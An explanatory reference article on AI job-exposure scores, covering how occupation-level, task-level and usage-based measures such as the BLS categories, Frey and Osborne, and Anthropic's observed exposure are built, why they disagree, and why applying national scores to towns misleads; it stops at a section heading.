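# Why national AI job-exposure estimates mislead when applied to regions and towns

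## What is an AI exposure score, and how does it become a figure for a town?

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could do or speed up. It is not a probability of job loss. Researchers produce one score per occupation for the whole United States, either by comparing what AI systems can do with the occupation's tasks or by looking at what people already ask AI systems to do. Government agencies, think tanks and newspapers combine these national scores with counts of local jobs and publish the results for states, counties and cities. The mix of jobs is the only local information in those results.

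On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US federal agency that counts jobs and projects employment, published its own exposure ratings. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* draws on five outside sources to rate the exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. The very high group holds 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

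The bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment or wages, or estimates of how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers AI will replace. It also warns that a "low" rating does not mean an occupation is safe.

### Occupations and tasks

In federal statistics, an occupation is a group of jobs with similar duties. Statisticians use the Standard Occupational Classification, last revised for 2018, to assign each worker to one occupation based on the work they do. Two people with the same job title can therefore belong to different occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* on the system. Someone whose job fits two occupations goes into the one that needs more skill, and someone whose job fits none goes into a residual "All Other" occupation.

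A task is a single piece of work within an occupation, such as entering invoices or answering callers' questions. Most exposure research uses tasks from O*NET, a public database that the North Carolina Department of Commerce develops with a grant from the US Department of Labor. O*NET has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, which link to broader work activities at several levels. Task-level methods score each task and add up the scores, while occupation-level methods score the occupation as a whole from the abilities it requires or its general characteristics.

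O*NET gathers its descriptions from people who hold the jobs, occupational experts and analysts, employers' job postings, and several other sources that now include machine learning. Its staff update parts of every profile each year. But each occupation has only one profile for the whole country, so O*NET lists the same tasks for a bookkeeper in Manhattan and a bookkeeper in a farm town.

### How the bureau built its categories

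Three of the bureau's five sources are theoretical. They compare AI capabilities with the abilities or tasks an occupation requires, and two of them rate tasks by whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two are usage-based measures, which researchers build by taking records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do and matching them to occupational tasks.

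The five sources use different scales, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics first turned every score into a percentile rank, meaning the share of occupations with a strictly lower score in the same source. Of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source, 211 had no score, and the bureau predicted those ranks from the other sources and from the occupation's broad group. It then took two medians for each occupation, one across the theoretical ranks and one across the usage ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, for example, gets a theoretical median of 0.7, which doesn't show that one source ranked it much lower. Finally, the bureau used a clustering algorithm, which groups items that lie close together, to divide the occupations into four groups.

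Ranking also discards how high the scores are. If every score in every source doubled, each occupation would keep its rank and therefore its category. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, and the bureau says explicitly that it does not indicate high or low exposure in absolute terms. The ratings are also old, since none of the theoretical sources covers AI after mid-2023, three years before the bureau published. Most of the five leave out image and video generation.

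### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from a US think tank, broadly describes exposure as the potential for AI to interact with a job, and calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurement. That seems a little harsh on the usage-based measures, which start from real requests. But as the bureau points out, those records do not directly show whether workers in a particular occupation used AI on the job. A request for help with a contract, for example, may come from a lawyer or a landlord.

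Adoption is the actual use of AI by workers or firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a US survey in which 46% of adults used LLMs at work by June or July 2025. That national percentage doesn't show which tasks they handed over or whether their employers were involved. Equitable Growth says researchers use exposure as a stand-in because no detailed measurements of this kind exist. The gap between exposure and adoption can last for years. A technical note in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) says that even when a technology advances quickly, employers and workers can need time to work out how to fit it into their business.

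Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings, because AI does work that people used to do. Adopting AI need not cause displacement. The same technical note points out that a new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing demand for the occupation, partly because tasks depend on one another. If software drafts all of a clerk's letters, somebody may still have to stand at the counter. All five of the bureau's sources treat an occupation's tasks as independent and ignore bottlenecks like this one. The bureau's categories also don't separate automation, where AI does the work instead of a person, from augmentation, where it helps the person do it.

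Occupations in the same category can therefore grow or shrink. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high group, but the bureau projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall 5% by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%, TechInformed reported. Jobs can also disappear for other reasons. The bureau expects the number of telephone operators to drop by nearly 28%, which it attributes to automated phone systems.

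Those are projections, but the changes already measured are also uneven within exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell 16% in relative terms, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found that men's employment grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree. An occupation has a single exposure score, which doesn't vary with a worker's age, sex or education.

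The Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps its employment projections separate from its exposure categories. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the projections assume productivity will grow much as it has in the past, and that staff adjust them for AI only where they find convincing evidence. The projections describe what would happen if a set of assumptions held, and the bureau declines to call them forecasts. State workforce agencies use them as an input to their own state and area projections, so a town may well receive both a national projection and a national exposure rating for the same occupation, and the two mean different things.

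### From a national score to a town

The usual way to get a figure for a town is the local exposure average. For each occupation, multiply its share of the town's jobs by its national score, then add up the results:

$$E_r = \sum_o s_{ro} \, x_o$$

Here $E_r$ is the average for place $r$, $s_{ro}$ is the share of jobs there in occupation $o$, and $x_o$ is the occupation's national score. The formula amounts to giving every job in the place its occupation's national score and taking the mean.

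The practice is older than ChatGPT. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans scored each occupation and used the scores to construct a measure for each county. Their occupation score is also one of the bureau's three theoretical sources. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, does something similar for every major US metropolitan area, but it uses sectors instead of occupations and weights them by the local mix of job postings. The bureau's categories are likely to be used in the same way. In the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the agency's director says it is working to combine the state's employment data with measures like these.

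Two invented towns show how the calculation works. Each has only three occupations, and the national scores come from one scoring method, called method 1 so that others can be added.

| Occupation | National score, method 1 | Town A: share of jobs | Town A: share × score | Town B: share of jobs | Town B: share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 0.6 | 30% | 0.18 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Professional | 0.4 | 10% | 0.04 | 25% | 0.10 |
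| Manual | 0.1 | 60% | 0.06 | 65% | 0.065 |
| Local exposure average | | | **0.28** | | **0.225** |

So Town A scores as more exposed than Town B. If the national scores measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up, 0.28 means AI could speed up 28% of the tasks in the average Town A job. It doesn't mean that 28% of the town's workers are exposed or that 28% of its jobs are at risk.

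The whole gap of 0.055 comes from the job mix, because each type of job has the same score in both towns. Town A's extra clerical jobs add 0.12, and its smaller professional and manual shares take away 0.065. Different job mixes can also produce the same average. A town with no clerical jobs, 60% professional jobs and 40% manual jobs would also score 0.28, but a retraining program that suited Town A could be useless there.

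Many published figures are shares instead of averages. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* uses each occupation's share of local employment to calculate exposed jobs as a share of all jobs in a county or metropolitan area. Such a share is calculated like an average, but a chosen cutoff turns every score into 1 (exposed) or 0 (not exposed). With a cutoff of 0.5, 30% of jobs in Town A are exposed, compared with 10% in Town B. With a cutoff of 0.3, the professional jobs count too, and the towns look almost alike, at 40% and 35%. Differences in definition can also produce very different figures for the same place. A state brief put 25% of Washington State's jobs in AI-exposed occupations, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Report details potential labor market impact of AI in Washington state* (2026), while SmartAsset's *Where AI could reshape the most jobs* (2026)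 put the state's highly exposed jobs at 5.7%.

### Four assumptions in the sum

The arithmetic for the two towns is correct, but whether 0.28 and 0.225 accurately describe them depends on four assumptions, which the rest of this reference tests.

Errors in the scores can change which town ranks as more exposed. If the clerical score were 0.325 instead of 0.6, and the other two scores stayed the same, the towns would tie. Below 0.325, Town B would be the more exposed, although nobody in either town had changed jobs. An error of the same amount in every occupation's score would do less harm, at least to the ranking, because it would move both towns' figures up or down together.

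The local job shares also have to be right. Moving one percentage point of a town's jobs from manual to clerical raises its average by 0.005, so the whole gap between the towns would disappear if a survey had recorded 11% of Town A's jobs as clerical when they were manual. An error that large would be much less surprising for a small town, where a survey reaches few employers, than for a state. The average also depends on whether it covers the jobs located in a place or the jobs its residents hold. Social Explorer (2026), a data company, offers its exposure index for both employment centers and neighborhoods, and the two can differ for the same place because a commuter suburb may be full of accountants but have hardly any accounting jobs.

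Using the formula also means treating a job as the same everywhere, since $x_o$ has no subscript for place. A clerical worker in Town A might spend the day on insurance forms, while one in Town B mostly deals with drivers at a loading dock, but both get 0.6. The national score may be accurate for the average American clerk and wrong for both of them, and a more careful count of local clerks would not correct that error.

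The last assumption is that exposure leads to the same outcome everywhere. Unlike the others, it isn't needed to calculate a town's average, but it is needed to conclude from Town A's higher average that Town A will lose more jobs, or gain more productivity, than Town B. Hiring Lab cautions that exposure is potential change, and that actual change depends on how quickly local employers adopt the technology. In a small town, that can depend on two or three firms, and the formula doesn't include their plans.

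## How do occupation-level and task-level methods score the same job?

The best-known set of automation scores gives bookkeeping clerks 0.98 out of 1. That score is neither the share of a clerk's tasks that could be automated nor the probability that the job will disappear. Other researchers have scored the same occupations by matching patents to tasks, judging how much time AI could save, or counting what people ask chatbots to do. Most of their scores also run from 0 to 1, so any of them can be used in the formula for a town's exposure.

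### From 47% to 9%

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization. They started from the 2010 edition of O*NET, which gave them 702 occupations after some merging. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the task lists and hand-labeled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about as 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data.

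For the rest they used a classifier, a statistical model that sorts items into categories. Its inputs were nine O*NET ratings of things they considered obstacles to automation. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces), two creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They fitted the model to the 70 labels and then calculated the probability that each occupation's label should be 1.

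None of those nine ratings concerns keeping accounts, and bookkeeping clerks were not among the 70 labeled occupations. Their score of 0.98 therefore means only that their ratings for dexterity, creativity and social skill resemble those of occupations labeled 1.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but it only measures agreement with their own labels, which could be wrong in a consistent way. They also replaced the labels with the model's output because they thought some labels were probably mistakes. Waiters and waitresses were labelled 0 by hand but got 0.94 from the model.

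Frey and Osborne classed every occupation with an automation probability above 0.7 as high-risk and added up the workers in those occupations, who made up 47% of US employment in 2010. They described these jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" and did not try to forecast how many would disappear. They considered what machines could do, but not whether employers would profit from using them.

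Three years later, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation. It used Frey and Osborne's scores without reassessing the technology, and examined how those scores relate to what individual workers do.

Their data came from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people about their tasks at work. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so Arntz and colleagues gave each US respondent every Frey and Osborne score that fell within the person's group. Then they ran a regression, which in simplified form is

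$$y_{ij} = \sum_n b_n x_{in} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is candidate score $j$ for person $i$, $x_{in}$ is characteristic $n$ of that person's job, $b_n$ is the estimated effect of that characteristic, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the unexplained part. Most of the characteristics are tasks, but others are gender, education, income and firm size. The regression predicts one score per person. Arntz and colleagues then gave more weight to the candidate scores closest to the prediction and reran the regression, repeating both steps until the weights settled. Only 9% of the US respondents had a final score of 70% or more.

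Arntz and colleagues' estimate differs from Frey and Osborne's because it replaces each occupation's score with a score predicted from each worker's own job. Both studies used the same country, cutoff and expert judgments about technology. The new survey doesn't explain the difference either, because when Arntz and colleagues assigned the same respondents plain occupation scores, they reproduced Frey and Osborne's pattern, with most jobs scoring either very high or very low.

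Arntz and colleagues explain the drop by noting that people in supposedly high-risk occupations do a lot of work that is hard to automate. In another US survey, which has finer occupation codes, only 24% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks could do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The figure was 4% for retail salespersons, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.92.

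This is a fair objection to scoring whole occupations, but it does not settle how much of the drop from 47% to 9% is real. Regression predictions bunch toward the middle because each one is roughly an average over people with similar jobs. Suppose two workers have occupation scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the regression predicts 0.65 and 0.55 for them. Their average is still 0.6, but the share above 0.7 has fallen from half to zero. Some of the drop probably comes from this effect. Also, some face-to-face contact may not protect a clerk if software can do everything between the meetings.

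Both figures are now outdated because they rest on what a group of researchers expected of machine learning and robots in 2013. At the time, Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the following decades. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), notes that such assumptions underestimated generative AI, and that newer exposure scores are high for writing, analysis and reasoning.

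### Abilities and patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans also score the occupation as a whole, but they start from AI's progress instead of the obstacles to it. According to the ILO brief, experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, assessed progress in areas such as image recognition and language modeling. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated how closely each area relates to the abilities listed in O*NET, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation's score is roughly the average link between its abilities and AI, weighted by how important each ability is to the job.

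Suppose a job needs only two abilities. Oral comprehension has an importance of 4 and a link to AI of 0.8, and arm-hand steadiness has an importance of 1 and a link of 0.2. The job scores (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68. The score doesn't depend on what the worker does with these abilities, so a bookkeeper and a tax inspector who needed the same abilities to the same degree would get the same score.

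That makes the method suitable for ranking occupations by how much they use abilities related to AI's progress. It is also easy to update, since nobody has to relabel thousands of tasks when experts issue new ratings of AI. But the score doesn't include an estimate of time saved.

Webb (2020) used patents instead of expert ratings to measure exposure to AI. He identified AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. For example, a patent title about classifying documents would yield "classify document". An occupation with many matching tasks would score as highly exposed. Because Webb scored individual tasks using public records, anyone can trace why an occupation got its score.

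The matching is literal, though, so it can miss that "reconcile accounts" and "match ledgers" describe nearly the same work. The ILO brief adds that many patented inventions never reach commercial scale, while a lot of AI software has no patent. Webb's scores are therefore more useful as a record of what inventors have been working on than as a guide to what a firm could buy and install.

### Tasks that AI could do in half the time

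Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a narrower question, which has made their scores the usual benchmark for research on language models. Would access to an LLM cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality? They gave each task one of three labels:

- **E0**, no exposure: the LLM saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1**, direct exposure: the LLM alone, used through something like ChatGPT, could halve the time.
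- **E2**, exposure with added software: the LLM alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could. The final version of this label includes tasks that depend on image tools.

They then combined the labels into three scores per occupation:

$$\alpha_o = \sum_t w_{ot}\,e^{1}_t$$

$$\beta_o = \sum_t w_{ot}\,(e^{1}_t + 0.5\,e^{2}_t)$$

$$\gamma_o = \sum_t w_{ot}\,(e^{1}_t + e^{2}_t)$$

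Here $e^1_t$ is 1 if task $t$ has the label E1 and 0 otherwise, and $e^2_t$ is defined the same way for E2. The weights $w_{ot}$ sum to 1 within occupation $o$, and tasks that O*NET marks as core get twice the weight of supplemental ones. The 2023 paper writes the third score as ζ, but it is often called gamma.

Suppose an occupation has three core tasks, labeled E1, E2 and E0, and one supplemental task labeled E2. Each core task has a weight of 2/7, and the supplemental task has a weight of 1/7. For the same worker and the same AI system, alpha is then 0.29, beta is 0.50 and gamma is 0.71.

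The spread is just as wide for the whole country. With the human labels, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only the LLM counts, and up to 49% have at least half exposed if added software counts in full. Beta, the compromise, gives about 19%. The 49% is close to Frey and Osborne's 47% by coincidence, since the 49% is the share of workers who could do at least half of their tasks much faster, and the 47% is the share in occupations that machines might take over completely.

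Eloundou and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 because added software requires additional investment. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle the right weight, because the weight expresses how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet.

The labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and from people, namely the authors and experienced annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The people mostly judged general work activities without knowing which occupations these belonged to, so very different work could fall under the same activity. For example, O*NET lists "Execute sales or other financial transactions" as one activity, but a casino cashier does it in person with cash and an online merchant does it at a computer. Barbers, oddly, came out with fairly high exposure, apparently because the scores did not reflect how much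 each task matters to the job.

These scores are a good starting point for deciding where in an occupation to try AI, because each task has its own label. The age of the labels is a more serious problem than the one with barbers. They describe early 2023 systems, while Mouchel and colleagues used seven openly available models to rescore the tasks, assuming a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and work in office software.

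### What people already use AI for

Anthropic (2026) produces its usage data by having Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts. In a March 2026 report on the labor market, Anthropic combined such data into a score called observed exposure for each occupation.

Mouchel and colleagues write out the calculation. Each task $t$ gets a value

$$r_t = [\text{work uses}_t \ge 100] \times [\beta_t \ge 0.5] \times a_t$$

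where each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The factor $a_t$ runs from 0.5, when people use Claude to help them with the task, to 1, when they hand the task over completely. The occupation's score is the average of $r_t$ over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of how much working time each task takes.

The second bracket contains Eloundou and colleagues' label for the task, so a task they rated E0 in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. Only 3% of usage in Anthropic's data falls in that group, but the measure still depends partly on the theoretical one that people often compare it with.

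The first bracket turns usage into a yes or a no, so a task with a hundred uses (about 0.0025% of an implied sample of roughly four million) counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. An occupation's score therefore measures how much of its work appears in Claude's records at all, not how many people in the occupation use Claude or how often.

Measured this way, AI use is far behind what Eloundou and colleagues thought possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical coverage at 94% of tasks and observed coverage at 33%. About 30% of workers are in occupations with no observed coverage, but zero coverage is hard to interpret. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that an LLM could speed it up but has not seen Claude do it. Legal restrictions could explain that, or pharmacies could be using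 another product.

In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling, so differences from older editions may partly reflect the new method. The same edition includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, which shows that the tasks in conversations match users' occupations only loosely. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers also ask for help with other kinds of work.

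Anthropic also asked these users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. These users rely on Claude often, and nearly a third work in computer and mathematical jobs, so a typical bookkeeper might answer differently.

In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review of methods for the O*NET program, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) explain that some studies of AI use match conversations to nearly 20,000 task statements and others to 332 broader work activities. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to the broader activities. Since many occupations share an activity, one kind of request can raise the scores of several occupations.

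Of these sources, only usage data can show a change as it happens, but they are also the only source that a company could stop publishing. Putka and colleagues recommend that the O*NET program develop its own AI indices, partly to depend less on outside data that nobody guarantees to maintain.

### One occupation, three scores

Data entry keyers are closely related to bookkeeping clerks in the federal classification and are among the ten occupations with the highest observed exposure. Frey and Osborne labeled them by hand as automatable and gave them a score of 0.99. Anthropic gives them 0.67, mainly because people do automate the job's main task, reading documents and entering the data.

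The 0.67 also sets a minimum for the task-level gamma score for keyers when that score is weighted by time. A task counts toward the 0.67 only if Eloundou and colleagues labeled it E1 or E2, and it can't count for more than its share of working time. Tasks with those labels must therefore take up at least 67% of a keyer's time.

| Method | What the number measures | Data entry keyers |
|---|---|---|
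| Frey and Osborne (occupation-level) | Probability that machines could do the whole job | 0.99 |
| Eloundou and colleagues' labels, gamma weighted by time (task-level) | Share of working time in tasks that AI, with added software if needed, could do in half the time | At least 0.67 |
| Anthropic (usage-based) | Share of working time in tasks for which people already use Claude at work, with a discount where Claude only assists | 0.67 |

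The 0.99 is a probability about a whole occupation, while the other two numbers are shares of its work, so an official who saw three high numbers side by side could wrongly conclude that the methods agree. The 0.67 in the last row could mean that people hand over tasks that fill two-thirds of a keyer's day, or that they get partial help with tasks that fill all of it.

Paralegals score 0.94 in Frey and Osborne's estimates, 0.53 on the beta measure from Eloundou and colleagues' labels, and 0.86 in Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 index, which is partly fitted to Claude usage. A beta of 0.53 doesn't show how much AI could do for a paralegal without further software. The share of tasks labeled E1 could be as low as 6%, if all the others were E2, or as high as 53%, if all the others were E0.

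The two methods differ most on physical work. Frey and Osborne gave dishwashers 0.77 and restaurant cooks 0.96, while Anthropic's March report lists dishwashers and cooks among the occupations with no coverage. Neither result is a mistake, because Frey and Osborne included robots and Anthropic's report measures chatbot use. Possible and actual use can also differ widely within robotics. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks.

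Scores that include robots are best for judging what machines might eventually do, though Frey and Osborne's are too old for that purpose. Eloundou and colleagues' labels, preferably in an updated version, suit decisions about which office tasks to speed up. Finding where AI is already in use requires usage data, though each AI company's data covers only its own customers. The choice matters for a map because a resort town full of cooks and dishwashers would look highly exposed with Frey and Osborne's scores and barely exposed with Anthropic's.

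## How far do the scores disagree, and why?

The resort town is an extreme case, because its figure depends on whether the score covers robots. Scores of exposure to language models agree better, though often not well enough to tell which of two similar towns is more exposed. They disagree for three reasons, each needing a different remedy: researchers define exposure differently, AI models rate the same task differently, and usage records come from different groups of people.

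### Different ideas of exposure

The task-based scores of Eloundou and colleagues and the ability-based scores of Felten and colleagues rank occupations in much the same way. Rai's *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* compared them across 773 occupations and found a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Webb's patent-based score is almost uncorrelated with either, at 0.03 with Felten's score and −0.03 with Eloundou's.

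Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They took Felten's score, Webb's score and four sets of ratings that different AI models had produced with Eloundou's rubric, and looked for a single hidden factor behind all six. Five of the scores correlated with that factor at 0.90 or more, and Webb's at 0.07. Webb's score is based on patents, which don't record what a chatbot can speed up, so averaging it with the others makes little sense.

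Rai concludes that Felten's and Eloundou's scores agree because both largely relabel cognitive work as AI exposure. He compared them with an index of the cognitive ability each occupation requires, which contains no information about AI. Felten's score correlated with it at 0.85 and Eloundou's at 0.70. Their correlations with a manual ability index were −0.91 and −0.83. Better-paid occupations score as more exposed overall, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, Rai found that the better-paid ones score as less exposed.

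The correlation alone doesn't prove much, because language models work with text and a good score should be high for jobs that involve a lot of reading and writing. The wage test is more damaging because it means a study using these scores can mistake other changes in office work for effects of AI. Webb's score passed Rai's test, but Rai points out that nobody has shown it measures exposure properly either.

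Even scores built from the same labels can disagree. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) introduced an index of how far AI can augment a job and compared it with existing ones. The new index correlated at 0.85 with Eloundou's gamma, which gives full credit to tasks that need added software, and at only 0.21 with alpha, which gives them none. Mouchel and colleagues found that most of the gap between their 2026 labels and the 2023 benchmark also lies in tasks that need added software. When those tasks get the benchmark's weight of 0.5, the version of their index fitted to Claude usage gives fewer exposed workers than the benchmark, but it gives more when only direct exposure counts.

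Exposure scores match actual use even less well than they match each other. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US workers about their tasks and found that exposure scores predict between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative occupations tend to have low adoption for their level of exposure, which Bick and colleagues think may be due to modest technology skills and rules on compliance and data privacy.

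### The same tasks, rated by different models

Once researchers have settled on a definition of exposure, they have to apply it to nearly 19,000 tasks, and much recent work uses an AI model to do this. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same O*NET tasks and the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues had used with GPT-4. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a 3.6-fold difference.

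The gaps for single occupations can be wider. GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* Claude also rated management jobs, from chief executive to factory supervisor, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. These differences seem to come as much from how the models interpreted the question as from what information they had about AI.

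Accounts of the study differ on what the 14% and 51% measure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes them as the share of the average job's tasks, which fits the study's abstract. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin herself, describes them as the share of occupations with high exposure. A newspaper reader would have no way to tell which is right.

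Yin and colleagues then used the ratings to estimate AI's effect on employment with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between more and less exposed groups. With data on individual workers, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. With county data, changing the rater turned a statistically significant negative estimate into an insignificant positive one.

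The positive estimate is statistically insignificant, so it does not show that AI created jobs. But a finding that exposed counties lost jobs is weak evidence if it disappears when the researcher asks a different chatbot. County results are the more fragile ones, probably because exposure differs much less between places than between occupations. In the two-town example, the occupation scores run from 0.1 to 0.6, while the town averages are only 0.055 apart. An error too small to change whether a clerk or a roofer scores higher can easily be larger than the difference between two places.

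Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on British jobs in *Nine Raters, One Index*, since revised to include 2026 models. They asked nine models from three companies to rate 44 tasks in each of 25 broad occupational groups, or 1,100 combinations. Their threshold for exposure was a time saving of 25%, half of Eloundou's. They then weighted the ratings by how important workers in a national survey said each task was to their own job.

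The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the rater. With one rater, raising the required time saving from 25% to 50% cut the share from 29% to 4%. Any headline that "X% of jobs are highly exposed" therefore depends on both the rater and the threshold.

Henseke and colleagues also measured which changes affect the ordering of tasks, using a reliability coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of ratings order the tasks identically. Rerunning the same prompt gave 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Small changes to the prompt gave 0.85. Moving between versions of Google's models gave 0.75, about the same as moving between companies (0.76). So a score can shift when researchers switch to a newer model from the same company.

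### Different users in the logs

Usage-based measures draw on records of AI use instead of a model's ratings, but they depend on who uses the product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations in platform records with those in the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app and 52% of the traffic from businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

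They then built ten versions of a usage-based score from Claude and Copilot data and put each into the same employment regression, with the same workers and controls. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest release of Claude's consumer data, and 0.22 points using the latest. The two releases were 14 months apart, and in that time 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

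In a separate comparison, Yin and Ogut constructed the same score twice, once from Claude's consumer data and once from its business data. The consumer data gave a significant negative estimate, and the business data gave a positive but insignificant one. They attribute the change of sign to the different mix of occupations. A skeptic might be a little more careful about the cause, because business traffic consists of requests sent by software, and a firm may automate quite different tasks from the ones its staff use chat for.

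Sorting conversations into tasks adds another error. Classification software usually has the text of a chat but not the user's occupation, so it tends to assign generic tasks. Bick and colleagues report that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. In O*NET, a lawyer who edits a contract is drafting legal documents, but the software lacks the information to classify the chat that way. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, no two of the four measures of task-level use correlated above 0.4.

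### Why the errors don't cancel out

Random error in the scores would be manageable. If each score equaled true exposure plus an error unrelated to anything else (classical measurement error), averages over many occupations would be nearly right because overestimates and underestimates would cancel. A regression would understate the effect of exposure but would not reverse its sign.

The errors in these scores are non-classical, meaning that they are related to true exposure or to other things that matter for jobs. Computer work, for example, is both highly exposed and heavily over-represented in the logs. Yin and Ogut write the usage-based score as $\lambda E + v$, where $E$ is true exposure, $\lambda$ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by 1, and $v$ is the remaining error. If the true effect of exposure on employment is $\beta$, a regression on the score tends toward

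$$\frac{\beta\,\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(E)}{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E) + \mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Take a true effect of −1, a variance of 4 for exposure and a variance of 1 for the error. With $\lambda = 1$, the classical case, the estimate is −0.8. It is −0.47 with $\lambda = 2$ and −1.0 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Collecting more conversations from the same platform doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without moving it toward the truth.

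This formula can't produce a change of sign as long as $\lambda$ is positive. The sign can change only if the error is related to some other cause of job growth. Suppose a rater overstates managers' exposure, and counties with many managers gained jobs because of remote work. Exposure would then appear to increase employment.

Remote work appears to confound estimates of how AI exposure affects hiring. Across British occupations, Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between their exposure index and the share of people who mainly work from home. After 2022, new job adverts fell in more exposed occupations relative to others, whichever of the nine raters was used. When Henseke and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in occupations suited to remote work, the estimates were significantly positive with seven raters and slightly negative with the other two, so a researcher using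 one rater could have reported either result in good faith.

A town average has a simpler version of the same problem. If a score for clerical work is 0.2 too high, it is 0.2 too high for every clerical worker in town, so the error does not average out, whether the town has 30 of them or 3,000.

### What rankings, averages and bounds can repair

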